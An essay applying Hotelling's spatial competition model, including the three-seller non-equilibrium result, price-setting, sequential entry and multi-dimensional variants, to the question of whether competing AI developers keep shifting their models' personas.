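# Does the Three-Seller Hotelling Result Mean That AI Developers Never Settle on a Model Persona?

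## The location game and three meanings of "settle"

Hotelling's location game is an economic model of competition. Sellers of the same product each pick a spot on a street, customers live along the street, and every customer buys from the nearest seller. Harold Hotelling, an American statistician and economist, published the original version in 1929. Economists and political scientists have since applied the game to choices such as the sweetness of drinks, the features of cars, and the platforms of political parties. With two sellers, both end up side by side in the middle. With three sellers, the game has no stable outcome, because wherever they stand, at least one of them would do better somewhere else.

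Companies that build AI chat models face a choice that looks similar. Each model has a persona, the characteristic manner and values that its developer trains into it. A persona can be warm or blunt, ready to help with almost anything or quick to refuse, and users differ in what they like. If three developers choose personas to win users, the three-seller result seems to imply that they can never stop changing them. Whether that follows depends on how well the game fits AI developers and on what "settle" means, which isn't obvious.

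### Two sellers on a street

The street runs from 0 to 1, customers are spread evenly along it, and both sellers charge the same fixed price. Seller A stands at 0.2 and seller B at 0.8. The customer at 0.5 is equally far from both, so each seller serves half the street.

Now B moves to 0.3. The halfway point between the sellers drops to 0.25, and B gets everyone to the right of it, which is 75% of the customers. A can then hop over B to 0.31 and win 69.5%. B hops to 0.32 and gets 68.5%. Each hop wins a little less than the last, and the hopping stops when both sellers stand at 0.5. From there, a seller who steps away to 0.6 keeps only the customers beyond 0.55, which is 45% of the street instead of 50%.

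The middle of the street matters only because it splits the customers in half. If half of them lived between 0 and 0.3, both sellers would end up at 0.3, the median. Osborne and Pitchik (1986), in *The Nature of Equilibrium in a Location Model*, prove that if there is a single median, the only stable outcome of the two-seller game has both sellers at the median.

### Who found the three-seller result

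Hotelling's own model, in *Stability in Competition* (1929), let the sellers choose prices as well as places. A buyer paid the price plus the cost of carrying the goods home, and the two sellers adjusted their prices until neither could gain by changing them again. Hotelling then held one seller still and found that the other would set up shop right next to the first, on the side with more of the street. Aydinonat and Köksal (2019) point out in *Explanatory Value in Context* that Hotelling did not show that the two would end up in the centre. The economist Edward Chamberlin showed that in 1933, for fixed prices.

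The part about prices was wrong. Fifty years after Hotelling, d'Aspremont, Gabszewicz and Thisse showed in *On Hotelling's "Stability in Competition"* that when two sellers stand close together, no pair of prices is stable, because each seller can undercut the other and take the whole street. Hotelling's argument therefore doesn't establish where they will stand. Pitchik and Osborne (1987), in *Equilibrium in Hotelling's Model of Spatial Competition*, note that William Vickrey had pointed out the same problem in 1964. The three-seller result holds in the fixed-price game, which avoids this problem because sellers can't undercut each other. The fixed-price game also suits Hotelling's political example better than his own model does, because votes have no price.

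Hotelling wrote one short paragraph about a third seller, saying that a newcomer would set up close to A or B, "but not between them", and that as more sellers arrived they would "cluster unduly". Hotelling did not suggest that the sellers might keep moving forever, or ask what the seller in the middle would do next. If A stands at 0.49, B at 0.51 and the newcomer at 0.52, B is left with 1.5% of the street and would gain by moving. Chamberlin came closer to recognizing this problem. According to Aydinonat and Köksal, Chamberlin saw that the clustering breaks down once a third seller enters, and that with more than three sellers some may group together while the groups stay apart. That is a claim about where sellers locate, and it takes a further step to conclude that three sellers have no stable arrangement.

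That step came in later work on the fixed-price game. Lerner and Singer (1937), in *Some Notes on Duopoly and Spatial Competition*, studied the game with three or more sellers, and Osborne and Pitchik credit the theorem for three to Eaton and Lipsey (1975), in *The Principle of Minimum Differentiation Reconsidered*. The outer sellers gain by moving closer to the middle one, until the middle one does better by jumping outside. This holds even if customers are unevenly spread, as long as they live all along the street and are not concentrated at single points. A 1972 working paper by Eaton and Lipsey, an earlier version of the same work, had already concluded that sellers all crowd together only when there are two. Calling the three-seller result "Hotelling's" therefore gives Hotelling a little too much credit, since he seems not to have suspected it.

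### From shops to personas

Hotelling applied his model to differences other than physical location, as the AI case requires. He called distance "only a figurative term for a great congeries of qualities". In one example, two cider merchants are side by side, but one sells a sweeter cider than the other, and customers vary in how sour they like it. In another, the Republican and Democratic parties move closer together on tariffs.

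For AI, the sellers are developers, the customers are users, and the street is a persona or value axis, a single scale on which models differ and each user has a favourite point. The scale might run from permissive at 0 to cautious at 1. A developer's position is the point where it places its model. A user at 0.3 would like a model that refuses occasionally, and picks whichever model is closest to that point.

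A developer's *share* is the fraction of all users who choose its model. If users are spread evenly and the two models are at 0.2 and 0.3, the shares are 25% and 75%. The *user distribution* is how users' favourite points are spread along the axis. It may be even, or it may have half of all users below 0.3.

A *best response* is the position that gives a developer the largest share of users, given where its rivals are. If users are evenly spread and the only rival is at 0.5, the best response is also 0.5. If the rival is at 0.4, the developer does best just above 0.4, but no exact best point exists, because 0.401 beats 0.41, 0.4001 beats both, and 0.4 itself yields only half the users. Economists usually take the best response here to be "as close as possible" to the rival.

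A *pure equilibrium* is a set of definite positions from which no single developer can gain by moving, such as two models at 0.5. In a *mixed equilibrium*, each developer draws its position at random from a probability distribution, and none can gain by changing its own distribution. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, an opponent can exploit a player who always makes the same throw, but not one who picks each throw at random with probability one third. The theorem rules out only pure equilibria in the three-seller game, which does have mixed ones.

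Anyone who applies the theorem to AI developers also takes on the assumptions behind it:

- There is one axis. Hotelling allowed for products that differ in several ways at once, but the three-seller theorem is about a line.
- Each developer has one position. It offers no menu of personas and no separate models for separate groups of users, although Hotelling noted that a single firm may control several points.
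- Every user picks exactly one model, and it is always the closest. Hotelling's shoppers were stickier than that. Some stayed with a shopkeeper who was a relative or "a fellow Elk or Baptist" (the Elks are an American fraternal lodge), and Hotelling let the cost of transport stand in for all such ties.
- All models cost the same and are equally good. A lot hangs on this. Eiselt, in *A Hotelling Model with Differential Weights and Moving Costs*, showed that if one seller is even slightly more attractive than the other, a game with just two sellers has no pure equilibrium either.
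- Moving is free. Retraining a model costs nothing, takes no time and annoys nobody.
- Share is all that developers want. A company that has convictions about how its model should behave, or that earns far more from some users than from others, is playing a different game.

Probably none of these assumptions is exactly true of any AI developer. The argument could still hold, since a conclusion can survive a false assumption if it doesn't depend on it much. But conclusions from this family of models have often depended heavily on their assumptions. Aydinonat and Köksal recount how one economist after another changed a single assumption and found that Hotelling's sellers no longer clustered. This happened when buyers had a limit on what they would pay, when the street became a circle, and when the number of sellers rose. Hotelling thought that an uneven spread of customers would make no essential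 difference, but Eaton and Lipsey found that it did. The three-seller theorem is sounder than Hotelling's original claim because it does follow from its assumptions, but its conclusion may be just as sensitive to changes in them.

### Three things "settle" can mean

Someone who says that developers will never settle on a persona might mean that there will always be a developer with a reason to move. This is the sense in which the theorem is about settling at all. A pure equilibrium is a set of positions that gives nobody a reason to move, and with three sellers there isn't one. (Hotelling's "stability" was a different idea again, "the tendency to return after small displacements", and he applied it to prices.)

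In Osborne and Pitchik's formal version of the game, each firm chooses a location once, at the same time as the others. The theorem is that for any three choices, at least one firm could have chosen better. This does not imply that any firm moves, let alone that firms keep moving forever. To reach that conclusion, we would have to add assumptions about who moves when, how far ahead they look and what a move costs them. Osborne and Pitchik think their one-shot game makes sense because many location decisions are more or less irreversible, and they say that if firms can relocate afterwards, the right model is a repeated game.

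The speaker might instead mean that positions will in fact keep changing. This can be false even where the theorem holds. A developer may see a better position and stay where it is, because the extra users would not bring in enough revenue to cover the retraining, or because it expects a rival to copy the move within weeks. Eiselt works out a case of the first kind, in which two unequal sellers chase each other along the street as long as moving is free. Once a move costs at least as much as the customers it would win are worth, they stop, even though one of them would still move if moving were free. Eiselt calls the result an equilibrium, which is reasonable if the payoff includes the cost of moving, but it is an equilibrium of a different game from the one in the theorem.

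Developers can also keep changing their models' personas while in equilibrium at every moment. Two developers at the median have no reason to move, but if users come to prefer blunter models next year, the median shifts and both developers shift with it.

Or the speaker might mean that the range of personas on offer across the whole market will never become steady. Individual developers can keep moving while the overall pattern stays the same. Eiselt's two sellers do this when moves are free. In the worked example, the larger seller has twice the pull of the smaller one. The larger seller does best at its rival's location, where it takes all the customers. The smaller one then moves to the other half of the street, and the larger one follows. The smaller seller's successive stops, at about 0.56, 0.28, 0.64 and 0.32, close in on two fixed spots, one third and two thirds of the way along the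 street. Both sellers keep moving, but after a few rounds they always use the same two spots. Eiselt suggests calling this a "distance equilibrium". A mixed equilibrium is similarly steady if developers play it repeatedly, since the odds of each choice stay the same even though the choices vary.

The overall pattern may matter more to users of AI models than the incentives do. A user who likes a blunt model is fine as long as some company offers one, even if the company changes from year to year, though a user attached to one particular model would see it differently.

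The three readings also require different evidence. Release notes and user complaints can show whether a persona changed, but not whether its developer had something to gain by changing it, which is all the theorem covers. So years without a change would not contradict the three-seller result, nor would monthly changes confirm it.

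## The case that developers never settle

The argument that developers will never settle makes two claims. The first is that wherever three developers place their models, at least one could win users by moving. The second is that a company that can win users by moving will eventually do so. The theorem supports the first claim, and with three developers the incentive to move is large, but the second claim needs assumptions that the theorem doesn't contain.

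### Why three developers have no resting point

Suppose three developers are in a pure equilibrium, where none of them can gain by moving. Suppose also that the leftmost developer has its point to itself. It serves everyone from the left end of the axis to the halfway point between itself and its nearest rival. If it moves slightly to the right, the halfway point moves right by half as much. The developer gains the users between the old and new halfway points and loses nobody, because no rival stands to its left. This contradicts the equilibrium, so another developer must share the leftmost point, and by the same argument another must share the rightmost point.

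With only three developers, the middle one has to be the partner of both others, so all three must stand at the same point. Each then has a third of the users. But at least half of the users are on one side of that point, and a developer that moves slightly that way gets nearly all of them. If all three stand at 0.5, moving to 0.51 raises a developer's share from 33.3% to 49.5%. If they all stand at 0.3, moving to 0.31 raises it to 69.5%. So this isn't an equilibrium either, and no other candidates remain.

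The three developers can settle only if many users have exactly the same favourite point. If 40% of users want exactly 0.5 and 30% lie on each side, three developers at 0.5 get a third of the users each. A developer that moves to either side gets at most 30%, so all three stay. A cluster of users around 0.5 isn't enough, however tight it is, because a developer can still gain by moving slightly to one side of the cluster's middle.

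With three developers and evenly spread users, at least one developer can always gain about ten percentage points or more by moving, so the incentive to move is never too small to matter. To see this, let *g* be the most that any developer can gain from a move.

- An outer developer that moves right up to the middle one gains half the distance between them. So each outer developer is within 2*g* of the middle one, and the outer two are at most 4*g* apart.
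- The middle developer serves half of the stretch between the outer two, which is at most 2*g*.
- At least 1 − 4*g* of the users lie outside that stretch, so one end of the axis has at least ½ − 2*g* of them. The middle developer can get almost all of these by jumping over its neighbour, which is a gain of at least ½ − 4*g*.
- That gain can't be more than *g*, so *g* is at least 0.1.

The most any developer could gain by moving is smallest when the three are at 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7. Each outer developer has 40% of the market and could get almost 50% by moving, while the middle one has 20% and could get almost 30%. Letting two or three developers share a point doesn't bring the largest possible gain below 10 percentage points.

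### What the chase looks like

Developers A, B and C start at 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, with users spread evenly along the line. They take turns, and each moves to the position that gives it the largest share of users while the other two stay put. Positions come in steps of 0.01 so that there is always a best move.

| Move | A | B | C | A's share | B's share | C's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 35% | 30% | 35% |
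| 1. A moves | 0.49 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 49.5% | 15.5% | 35% |
| 2. B moves | 0.49 | 0.48 | 0.80 | 16% | 48.5% | 35.5% |
| 3. C moves | 0.49 | 0.48 | 0.50 | 1% | 48.5% | 50.5% |
| 4. A moves | 0.51 | 0.48 | 0.50 | 49.5% | 49% | 1.5% |
| 5. B moves | 0.51 | 0.49 | 0.50 | 49.5% | 49.5% | 1% |
| 6. C moves | 0.51 | 0.49 | 0.48 | 50% | 1.5% | 48.5% |
| 7. A moves | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.48 | 50.5% | 1% | 48.5% |

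A's first move takes users from B and leaves it with the stretch from 0.495 to 0.65. B jumps over A and does the same to A. C then closes in from the right, and A, which had almost half the users two moves earlier, has 1%. (At move 6, C could just as well have gone to 0.52.)

After move 3, the three models stand at 0.48, 0.49 and 0.50, and the developer in the middle moves next. The same is true after move 7, except that the developers have swapped places. The pattern repeats every four moves, and twelve moves after move 3, each developer is back where it was. This is a best-response cycle, a loop in which each move is the mover's best reply to the others' positions.

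Lerner and Singer described this sort of chase in 1937. The two outer firms move toward the middle one until it has no customers left, and it then "leapfrogs" to the outside and starts moving inward. Michael Teitz later called this "dancing equilibria". Eiselt (2011), in *Equilibria in Competitive Location Models*, notes that the phrase really means there is no equilibrium.

In the table, all the movement after move 3 happens between 0.48 and 0.51, and a user might not notice any of it. But that range depends on the order of moves. Suppose that the developers don't take turns, and the next to move is always the one with the smallest share among those that could gain by moving. A still goes first, because B can't improve on its 30%. A and B then leapfrog each other down the axis until both are at 0.27, where neither can gain by moving again. C, still at 0.8, moves to 0.28 and takes 72.5% of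 the users, and the leapfrogging starts again in the other direction. Before long, the developers are chasing each other back and forth between 0.25 and 0.75, and they never stop.

If 0 is permissive and 1 is cautious, taking turns produces three moderate, nearly identical models. Under the other rule, the industry swings from fairly permissive to fairly cautious and back. The users, the shares and the theorem are the same in both cases. Someone who expects developers never to settle could therefore be predicting either constant small adjustments or large swings, and the three-seller result doesn't show which is more likely.

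### Four developers or more

AI has more than three developers, which looks like a problem for this view. If users are spread perfectly evenly, three is the only number of sellers above one with no pure equilibrium. Four sellers can settle in two pairs, one a quarter of the way in from each end, and larger numbers also have pure equilibria.

But those arrangements depend on users being spread perfectly evenly. Eaton and Lipsey warn in their abstract that results for an even spread "do not generalize to any other density function". For smooth user distributions, they proved that a pure equilibrium can exist only if there are at most twice as many sellers as peaks, the points where users are locally densest. Osborne and Pitchik restate this rule.

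The reason is that each occupied point needs its own peak in user density. A developer alone between two rivals serves the users from halfway towards its left rival to halfway towards its right rival. When it moves right, both borders move right by half as much, so it gains users at the right border and loses users at the left. It will stay put only if users are equally dense at both borders. Even then, if users were sparser inside its territory than at the borders, a small move in either direction would gain more users than it lost. Users must therefore be denser somewhere inside the territory than at its borders, so the territory must contain a peak.

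If two developers share a point and one moves to the right, it loses users next to the shared point and gains users at its far border. The move gains it nothing only if users are at least as dense at the shared point as at the border. The same holds on the left, so their territory has a peak in it too. Three developers can't share a point, for the reason given in the proof above. There are therefore at most two developers for each peak.

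If users' tastes have a single peak, three or more developers have no pure equilibrium. With two peaks, four developers may have one, but five or more cannot. Three developers never have one, however many peaks there are, and seven would need at least four peaks. The ends of the axis can count as peaks, so five or more developers also have no pure equilibrium if users crowd towards both extremes. The number of peaks on a real persona axis is an open question, but one is a natural guess for a scale such as permissive to cautious, where most people probably want something moderate.

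A perfectly even spread of users is an exception to the rule because a developer that moves gains as many users at one border as it loses at the other, so it has no reason to move. But in *General distribution of consumers in pure Hotelling games*, Fournier (2016) considers a density of 1 + *εx*, where users become slightly more common towards the right, and proves that there is no pure equilibrium with three or more sellers, however small *ε* is.

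The leftmost pair of sellers shows why. One of the two can always step towards its right-hand neighbour, and the users it gains at the border with that neighbour are slightly more densely packed than those it loses next to its partner. If this step doesn't gain it users overall, the right half of the pair's territory has fewer users than the left half, so stepping left gains users instead. Stable arrangements for four or more sellers therefore exist only for one exact user distribution, which no real group of users has.

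This answers the objection about whether an equilibrium exists, but the gains from moving are much smaller than with three developers. Suppose users are 10% denser at the right end than at the left, and four developers keep the two-pair arrangement. The most profitable move is for a developer in the left-hand pair to relocate just to the right of the right-hand pair, which raises its share from 24.4% to 25.9%. The gains stay small even when users are strongly concentrated in the middle. If density rises in a straight line to a peak at 0.5 and falls the same way, four developers can stand in pairs at about 0.354 and 0.646 with 25% each. The best move for any of them is to 0.5, which yields 27.1%. A company could easily ignore a gain of about two percentage points, or fail to notice it in its usage figures.

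Fournier's main theorem is also evidence against the never-settle view. If the user distribution is reasonably smooth and there are enough sellers, there is always an arrangement in which no seller can increase its share by more than a chosen percentage. The proof uses a very cautious threshold for this, 66 sellers for a 10% slope and a 10% limit, although the four developers just described already meet that limit. So the twice-the-peaks rule extends the absence of a pure equilibrium to larger markets, but it doesn't show that developers in those markets have much reason to keep moving.

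The rule also assumes that users' tastes are smoothly distributed. It doesn't apply if users fall into a handful of types and everyone within a type has the same taste. *Equilibria in Large Position-Optimization Games* (2026) claims to be the first paper to derive results for Hotelling's game in that case.

### Three developers on a plane

Models differ in more than one respect, but adding a second axis does not give three developers an equilibrium when the market is a disc. Avner Shaked proved this in *Non-existence of Equilibrium for the Two-dimensional Three-firms Location Problem* (1975). As on the line, each firm picks one definite spot, firms don't compete on price, and customers go to the nearest firm. The disc might represent a market where models vary both from warm to blunt and from permissive to cautious.

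Part of the one-dimensional argument also works in a plane. If all three developers share a spot, any straight line through that spot has at least half the users on one side, and a developer that moves slightly to that side gets nearly all of them. Arrangements in which the developers are spread out are harder to rule out, because a plane has no leftmost developer to start from.

A second dimension can remove the equilibrium that two developers have on a line. *Competitive Location Problems* (2020) reports a theorem by Aoyagi and Okabe for two sellers on a convex area. The sellers have an equilibrium only if the area is symmetric about some point, and then both locate at that point. Otherwise, wherever they locate together, some line through that spot divides the market unevenly, and one of them gains by moving to the larger side. There is no particular reason to expect users' tastes to be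 symmetric in this way, so two developers competing on two axes may have no equilibrium, just as three developers on one axis have none.

The evidence is mixed for larger numbers of firms on a plane. Eaton and Lipsey tried several patterns on a disc, including a honeycomb and a ring of firms, with and without one in the centre. According to Eiselt, none of these patterns lasted once individual firms moved to better positions, and Eaton and Lipsey conjectured, based on simulations, that no equilibrium exists on a disc for more than two firms. *Competitive Location Problems* also cites a later finding by Okabe and Suzuki of a honeycomb equilibrium for a finite number of firms on a square.

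Limiting the developers' choices doesn't always help them settle. *Voronoi Choice Games* (2016) describes a three-player game on a plane that can lack a pure equilibrium even though each player has only two possible locations. The paper also notes that an equilibrium may still usually exist when the locations are random.

Political scientists have found the same problem in models of candidates choosing platforms. *Hotelling Games with Random Tolerance Intervals* (2019) reports that many versions of the political game have no equilibrium with more than two players. But the paper's own model, in which customers vary at random in how far they will travel, has an equilibrium for any number of players.

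### Does "no equilibrium" mean "always moving"?

At least one group of researchers has concluded that AI companies may never settle. In *Heterogeneous Data Game*, Xu, Wang and Li (2025) apply location theory to companies that each offer one machine-learning model to several groups of customers. They write that where no pure equilibrium exists, the market is "fundamentally unstable" and "providers continually adjust their strategies in response to each other".

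In Xu and colleagues' game, however, each provider chooses a model once and has no later chance to respond to the others. They also state that retraining is expensive, and give this as a reason to assume that each provider commits to a single model instead of choosing at random among several. That assumption is sensible, but it is hard to reconcile with continual adjustment, and the payoffs from which they derive the instability don't include the cost of retraining.

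*Market Games for Generative Models* (Wei, Shi and Zhang, 2026) makes a stronger case because it specifies a process. Platforms choose from a finite list of models and take turns switching to whichever suits them best. If no pure equilibrium exists, some platform has a reason to switch in every arrangement, so the switching never stops. Since the number of arrangements is finite, the platforms must eventually return to one they have already visited, and the switching cycles.

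The conclusion therefore follows if developers keep getting turns, moving is free, and each developer moves to the position that is best right now. The last condition assumes that a developer expects its rivals to stay where they are, which Eaton and Lipsey called "zero conjectural variation". A developer might believe this the first time it moves. But in the table, A moves to 0.49 for a share of 49.5%, and two moves later it has 1%. After that, it would be odd for A to keep expecting its rivals to stay where they are.

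The chase isn't profitable on average. Over the twelve-move cycle, each developer takes each role equally often, so each averages a third of the users. A and C both started with 35%, so despite repeatedly retraining their models, they average a slightly smaller share than if everyone had stayed put.

Now suppose that C anticipates this and stays at 0.8. A moves next to B as before, and the two leapfrog down the axis until both are at 0.27 with 26.75% each. Neither can do better while C stays where it is. C has 46.5%. It could get 72.5% by jumping to 0.28, but only until A and B responded. If C prefers the lasting 46.5%, all movement stops. The positions are still not a pure equilibrium, because C could increase its immediate share by moving. One patient developer is therefore enough to stop the movement, under the same assumptions about users and shares as before.

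A defender of the never-settle view could reply that this patience is fragile. C has to resist a gain of 26 percentage points for as long as the game lasts, and a new chief executive or a bad quarter might change its mind. C also has to know how its rivals will respond, which is much easier on a line with three evenly matched developers than in a real market. These points are fair, but they concern how companies are run and what they know about each other, and the three-seller theorem does not address either.

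In theory, too, competing AI providers don't always chase one another. *A Market for Accuracy* (Einav and Rosenfeld, 2025) studies providers whose users accept any model that gets their case right, and pick at random if several do. In that market, a series of best replies always reaches a pure equilibrium after finitely many moves. Hotelling's sellers keep moving because each customer goes to the closest one, so a tiny step can win a large block of customers at once.

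There is some evidence that AI developers choose personas with their rivals in mind. Asimov Addendum's *Differentiation and personality in AI models* describes ChatGPT as careful and accommodating, and Grok as the "rebellious one", which Elon Musk built as an alternative to what he saw as softness in the rest of the industry. In the terms of the game, Grok's developer was a newcomer that made one move, choosing a position away from its rivals. This would become a chase only if OpenAI or another rival shifted its own model in response, and Grok's developer then moved again.

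## The case that developers do settle

If users are evenly spread, the three-seller result disappears when a fourth company enters, and the future of AI personas is unlikely to depend on whether there are three companies or four. A better argument that developers will settle is that the basic game leaves out several features of real markets. Companies set prices, they enter one after another, and some customers would rather buy nothing than buy something they dislike. Some versions of the game with these features have an equilibrium even with three developers.

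### Four, five, six and more

Eaton and Lipsey worked out every pure equilibrium for evenly spread users. *Fault-Tolerant Hotelling Games* (Avin, Cohen and colleagues, 2018) restates the answer as two conditions. First, each of the two outermost sellers must have another seller right beside it. Second, no seller's total share may be smaller than the share another seller draws from one side, because the smaller seller could win that side by moving next door. Three sellers can't meet both conditions, because the middle one would have to be right beside both of the others, which would leave it almost no users.

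For four sellers, the two pairs at 1/4 and 3/4 are the only arrangement that does. Five also have a single arrangement, with two at 1/6, one at 1/2 and two at 5/6. The developer in the centre gets 33.3% and the other four get 16.7% each. That looks unfair enough to start a fight, but nobody can do anything about it:

| Who moves | New position | Share before | Share after |
|---|---|---|---|
| A developer at 1/6 | Left of 1/6 | 16.7% | Under 16.7% |
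| | Between 1/6 and 1/2 | 16.7% | 16.7% |
| | Exactly 1/2 | 16.7% | 16.7% |
| | Between 1/2 and 5/6 | 16.7% | 16.7% |
| | Exactly 5/6 | 16.7% | 11.1% |
| | Right of 5/6 | 16.7% | Under 16.7% |
| The developer at 1/2 | Elsewhere between 1/6 and 5/6 | 33.3% | 33.3% |
| | Exactly 1/6 or 5/6 | 33.3% | 16.7% |
| | Outside either pair | 33.3% | Under 16.7% |

Developers at 5/6 face the same options in mirror image. No move gains anything, so this is a pure equilibrium.

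With six or more developers there are infinitely many equilibria, so the theory allows them to settle but doesn't determine where. With six, the outer pairs stand at *x* and 1 − *x*, and the two inner developers stand at 3*x* and 1 − 3*x*. Avin and colleagues show that any *x* from 1/8 up to just under 1/6 works. At 1/8, the inner two have 25% each and the outer four have 12.5% each. Near 1/6, all six have almost the same share. At exactly 1/6, the inner two meet in the middle. This fits the pattern that Game Theory 101's *Hotelling's Game/Median Voter Theorem with an Even Number of Competitors* gives for any even number *n*, with pairs at 1/*n*, 3/*n* and so on.

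Counting the developers behind ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok and Meta's assistant gives five, and adding those behind DeepSeek, Qwen, Kimi and Mistral gives nine. With either number of sellers, the Hotelling model has a pure equilibrium when customers are spread evenly along the line. But a business that will only consider the strongest models might be choosing among OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which is the three-seller case again.

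This count is weak evidence that developers settle. The twice-the-peaks rule shows how easily an uneven spread of users removes these equilibria, and they are unstable even when users are spread evenly. The table contains many ties, where a developer can move without changing its own share, and one such move can be enough to start the others moving again. For example, the developer at 1/2 loses nothing by moving to 0.6, but this cuts the share of each developer at 5/6 from 16.7% to 14.2%. One of them could then get 21.7% by moving into the widened gap to the left of 0.6.

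Making the game more realistic can also remove an equilibrium. Avin and colleagues let each seller drop out at random, as a shop might close for illness or a chatbot might go offline, and prove that no equilibrium exists with three or more sellers. In the four-developer arrangement, while both developers at 1/4 are online, one of them can step towards the middle without losing any users overall. If its partner then goes offline, it becomes the leftmost developer and has more users than if it had stayed at 1/4. The chance that both right-hand rivals fail at once works against the step but is smaller, so the step is worth taking and the arrangement is no longer an equilibrium.

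In Peters, Schröder and Vermeulen's *Waiting in the queue on Hotelling's Main Street*, customers weigh waiting time as well as distance, much as users might avoid an overloaded chatbot. An equilibrium exists for small even numbers of firms, but not for small odd numbers, including three.

### Prices give rivals a reason to keep apart

In the basic game, a developer that copies its neighbour's persona takes half the neighbour's users and faces no penalty. If developers also set prices, two with identical products compete on price alone, and each undercuts the other until neither makes any profit.

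d'Aspremont and colleagues worked this out for two sellers who choose positions first and prices afterwards. They assumed that the cost to a buyer of a mismatch rises with the square of the distance, so that a product twice as far from the buyer's taste is four times as annoying. If the two sellers stand equally far from the ends, their formulas give each a price proportional to the gap between them. Take the units in which sellers at 0 and 1 charge 1. At 0.25 and 0.75 they charge 0.5, and at the same point they charge nothing. They have half the buyers each in all three cases, so every step together simply costs them money.

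A seller also loses revenue if it alone moves toward the other. Suppose A moves from 0 to 0.1 while B stays at 1. If prices stayed the same, A's share would rise from 50% to 55%. But B cuts its price to 0.87 because its rival is now closer, and A cuts its own to 0.93. A ends up with 51.7% of the buyers and about 4% less revenue. Both sellers therefore stay at the ends.

The outcome depends heavily on how the mismatch cost rises with distance. Pitchik and Osborne find that if it rises in proportion to distance, as Hotelling assumed, two sellers settle 0.27 from the ends, but their prices don't settle. Each seller draws its price at random, usually from a high range and sometimes from a low one, which Pitchik and Osborne compare to occasional sales. In a market like that, developers would keep their personas fixed while their prices varied.

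With three or more firms, the results conflict. Economides (1993), in *Hotellings Main Street with More Than 2 Competitors*, finds that evenly placed firms have stable prices but not stable positions. From any starting pattern in which the whole market buys, firms gain by moving towards the central firm, so this model has no equilibrium in positions, even though firms also set prices.

Brenner (2005), in *Hotelling Games with Three, Four, and More Players*, uses the squared mismatch cost and gets the opposite answer, finding equilibria for up to nine firms. The outer firms locate somewhat inside the ends of the line and charge more than the firms between them. Feldin (2012), in *Three firms on a unit disk market*, explains why the outer firms don't go all the way to the ends, as two firms would. A firm with neighbours on both sides is reluctant to answer an intruder with a deep price cut,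 because it would also lose money on the other side, so moving closer to it is less dangerous than moving closer to a sole rival.

The equilibrium for three can be calculated from the price equations in Economides, Howell and Meza (2002), in *Does it Pay to be First?*. Call the positions *x*₁, *x*₂ and *x*₃ from left to right, the two gaps *d* and *e*, and their sum *D*. With production costs of zero and a mismatch cost equal to the squared distance, revenues are:

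- left-hand firm: (*d*/8) × [*x*₁ + *x*₂ + (2 + *D*)*e*/(3*D*)]²
- middle firm: (2 + *D*)²*de*/(18*D*)

The middle firm earns most when *d* and *e* are equal, so it stands halfway between the others. In a symmetric arrangement, 4 − *D* must equal 3*D* + 1 for the left-hand firm to gain nothing from a small step in either direction. That makes *D* equal to 3/4 and puts the three firms at 1/8, 1/2 and 7/8. Longer moves also lose money. If the left-hand firm moves to 0.49, right beside the middle firm, which is the move that starts the chase in the fixed-price game, its share rises from 27% to 44%, but its price falls by 96% and its revenue by 93%.

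On a disc, too, three firms have an equilibrium when they can set prices. Shaked showed that there is none when prices are fixed. In Feldin's equilibrium with price-setting, the firms are equally far from each other and equally far from the centre, well inside the edge.

| Source | Market | Cost of a mismatch | Resting positions? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economides | Line, three or more firms | In proportion to distance | None if everyone buys |
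| Brenner | Line, three to nine firms | Distance squared | Yes, with the outer firms inside the ends |
| Feldin | Disc, three firms | Distance squared | Yes, evenly spaced and inside the edge |

In *Hotelling was Right*, Xefteris proves that Hotelling's original game with prices, where costs are proportional to distance, does have an equilibrium in which both sellers choose the same spot, and says that the result extends to many firms. So whether price-setting firms settle, and whether they end up together or apart, seems to depend on details that nobody has measured for AI users.

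The squared cost is perhaps the better guess for a persona, since someone may hardly notice a model that is slightly too cautious but give up on one that constantly refuses. But a mismatch cost that rises ever faster doesn't guarantee stable prices. d'Aspremont and colleagues mention an example with such costs where no price equilibrium exists.

### Subscriptions and metered access

Most people use chatbots for free or for one of a few similar monthly fees, and a developer can't cut the price of a free chatbot without paying people to use it. This resembles the fixed-price game, in which copying a rival's persona doesn't lead to price cuts and three developers can't settle.

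Developers that charge similar fees may still be competing on price. In the equilibrium at 1/8, 1/2 and 7/8, the outer firms' price is only about 18% above the middle firm's, and two evenly matched sellers at the ends of the line charge the same price. If a developer would cut its fee when a rival released a model with nearly the same persona, that threat could keep the personas apart without a price war ever happening.

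Businesses that build on a model usually pay by the amount of text it processes. Prices differ from model to model and are easy to compare, so the Hotelling models that include prices fit better here. But persona may not have much to do with the price. A company that uses a model to sort invoices will pay for accuracy and speed and may not care whether it's warm or blunt. If two models differ greatly in ability, making their personas more alike won't drive their prices down to cost. Price competition probably gives developers a reason to settle on a persona in the business market, but that reason is weaker in the market of people who chat with a model every day, where persona matters most.

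### Entering one at a time

In the bare game, all the sellers choose at once, but AI developers arrived one after another. An early entrant can think about who will come next. Prescott and Visscher (1977) modeled sequential entry in *Sequential Location among Firms with Foresight* because they thought standard theory made firms naive about their rivals and ignored "the substantial costs of relocating". Each firm in their model correctly predicts how later firms will respond to its choice.

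Dewatripont (1987), in *The Role of Indifference in Sequential Models of Spatial Competition*, sets out their result for three firms with fixed prices. The first firm locates at 0.25, the second at 0.75 and the third at 0.5. The first two get 37.5% each and the third gets 25%. The first firm chooses 0.25 because if it chose a spot further in, say 0.3, the second could choose a location that made the third locate on the first firm's outer side.

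The third firm's choice of 0.5 is less certain, because it gets 25% anywhere between 0.25 and 0.75. Prescott and Visscher assumed that it would take the midpoint, a restriction they called arbitrary. Dewatripont drops this assumption and finds a range of possible outcomes. Since the last firm gets the same share anywhere in the gap, it can credibly threaten to settle right next to a rival that chooses a location it doesn't want. The best outcome it can get this way puts the first firm at 0.10, the second at 1 and itself at 0.40. The last firm then gets 45%, the first 25% and the second 30%. Dewatripont points out that if the last firm does this well, it's hard to see why any firm would agree to go first.

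In all of these outcomes, the firms stay put only because the model rules out moving. Dewatripont explicitly assumes that relocation is "prohibitively costly". Without that assumption, the firm at 0.25 could move to 0.49 and raise its share from 37.5% to 49.5%, and the firms would keep relocating in response to one another. With fixed prices, then, foresight at entry explains where developers would start, but only a high relocation cost would keep them there.

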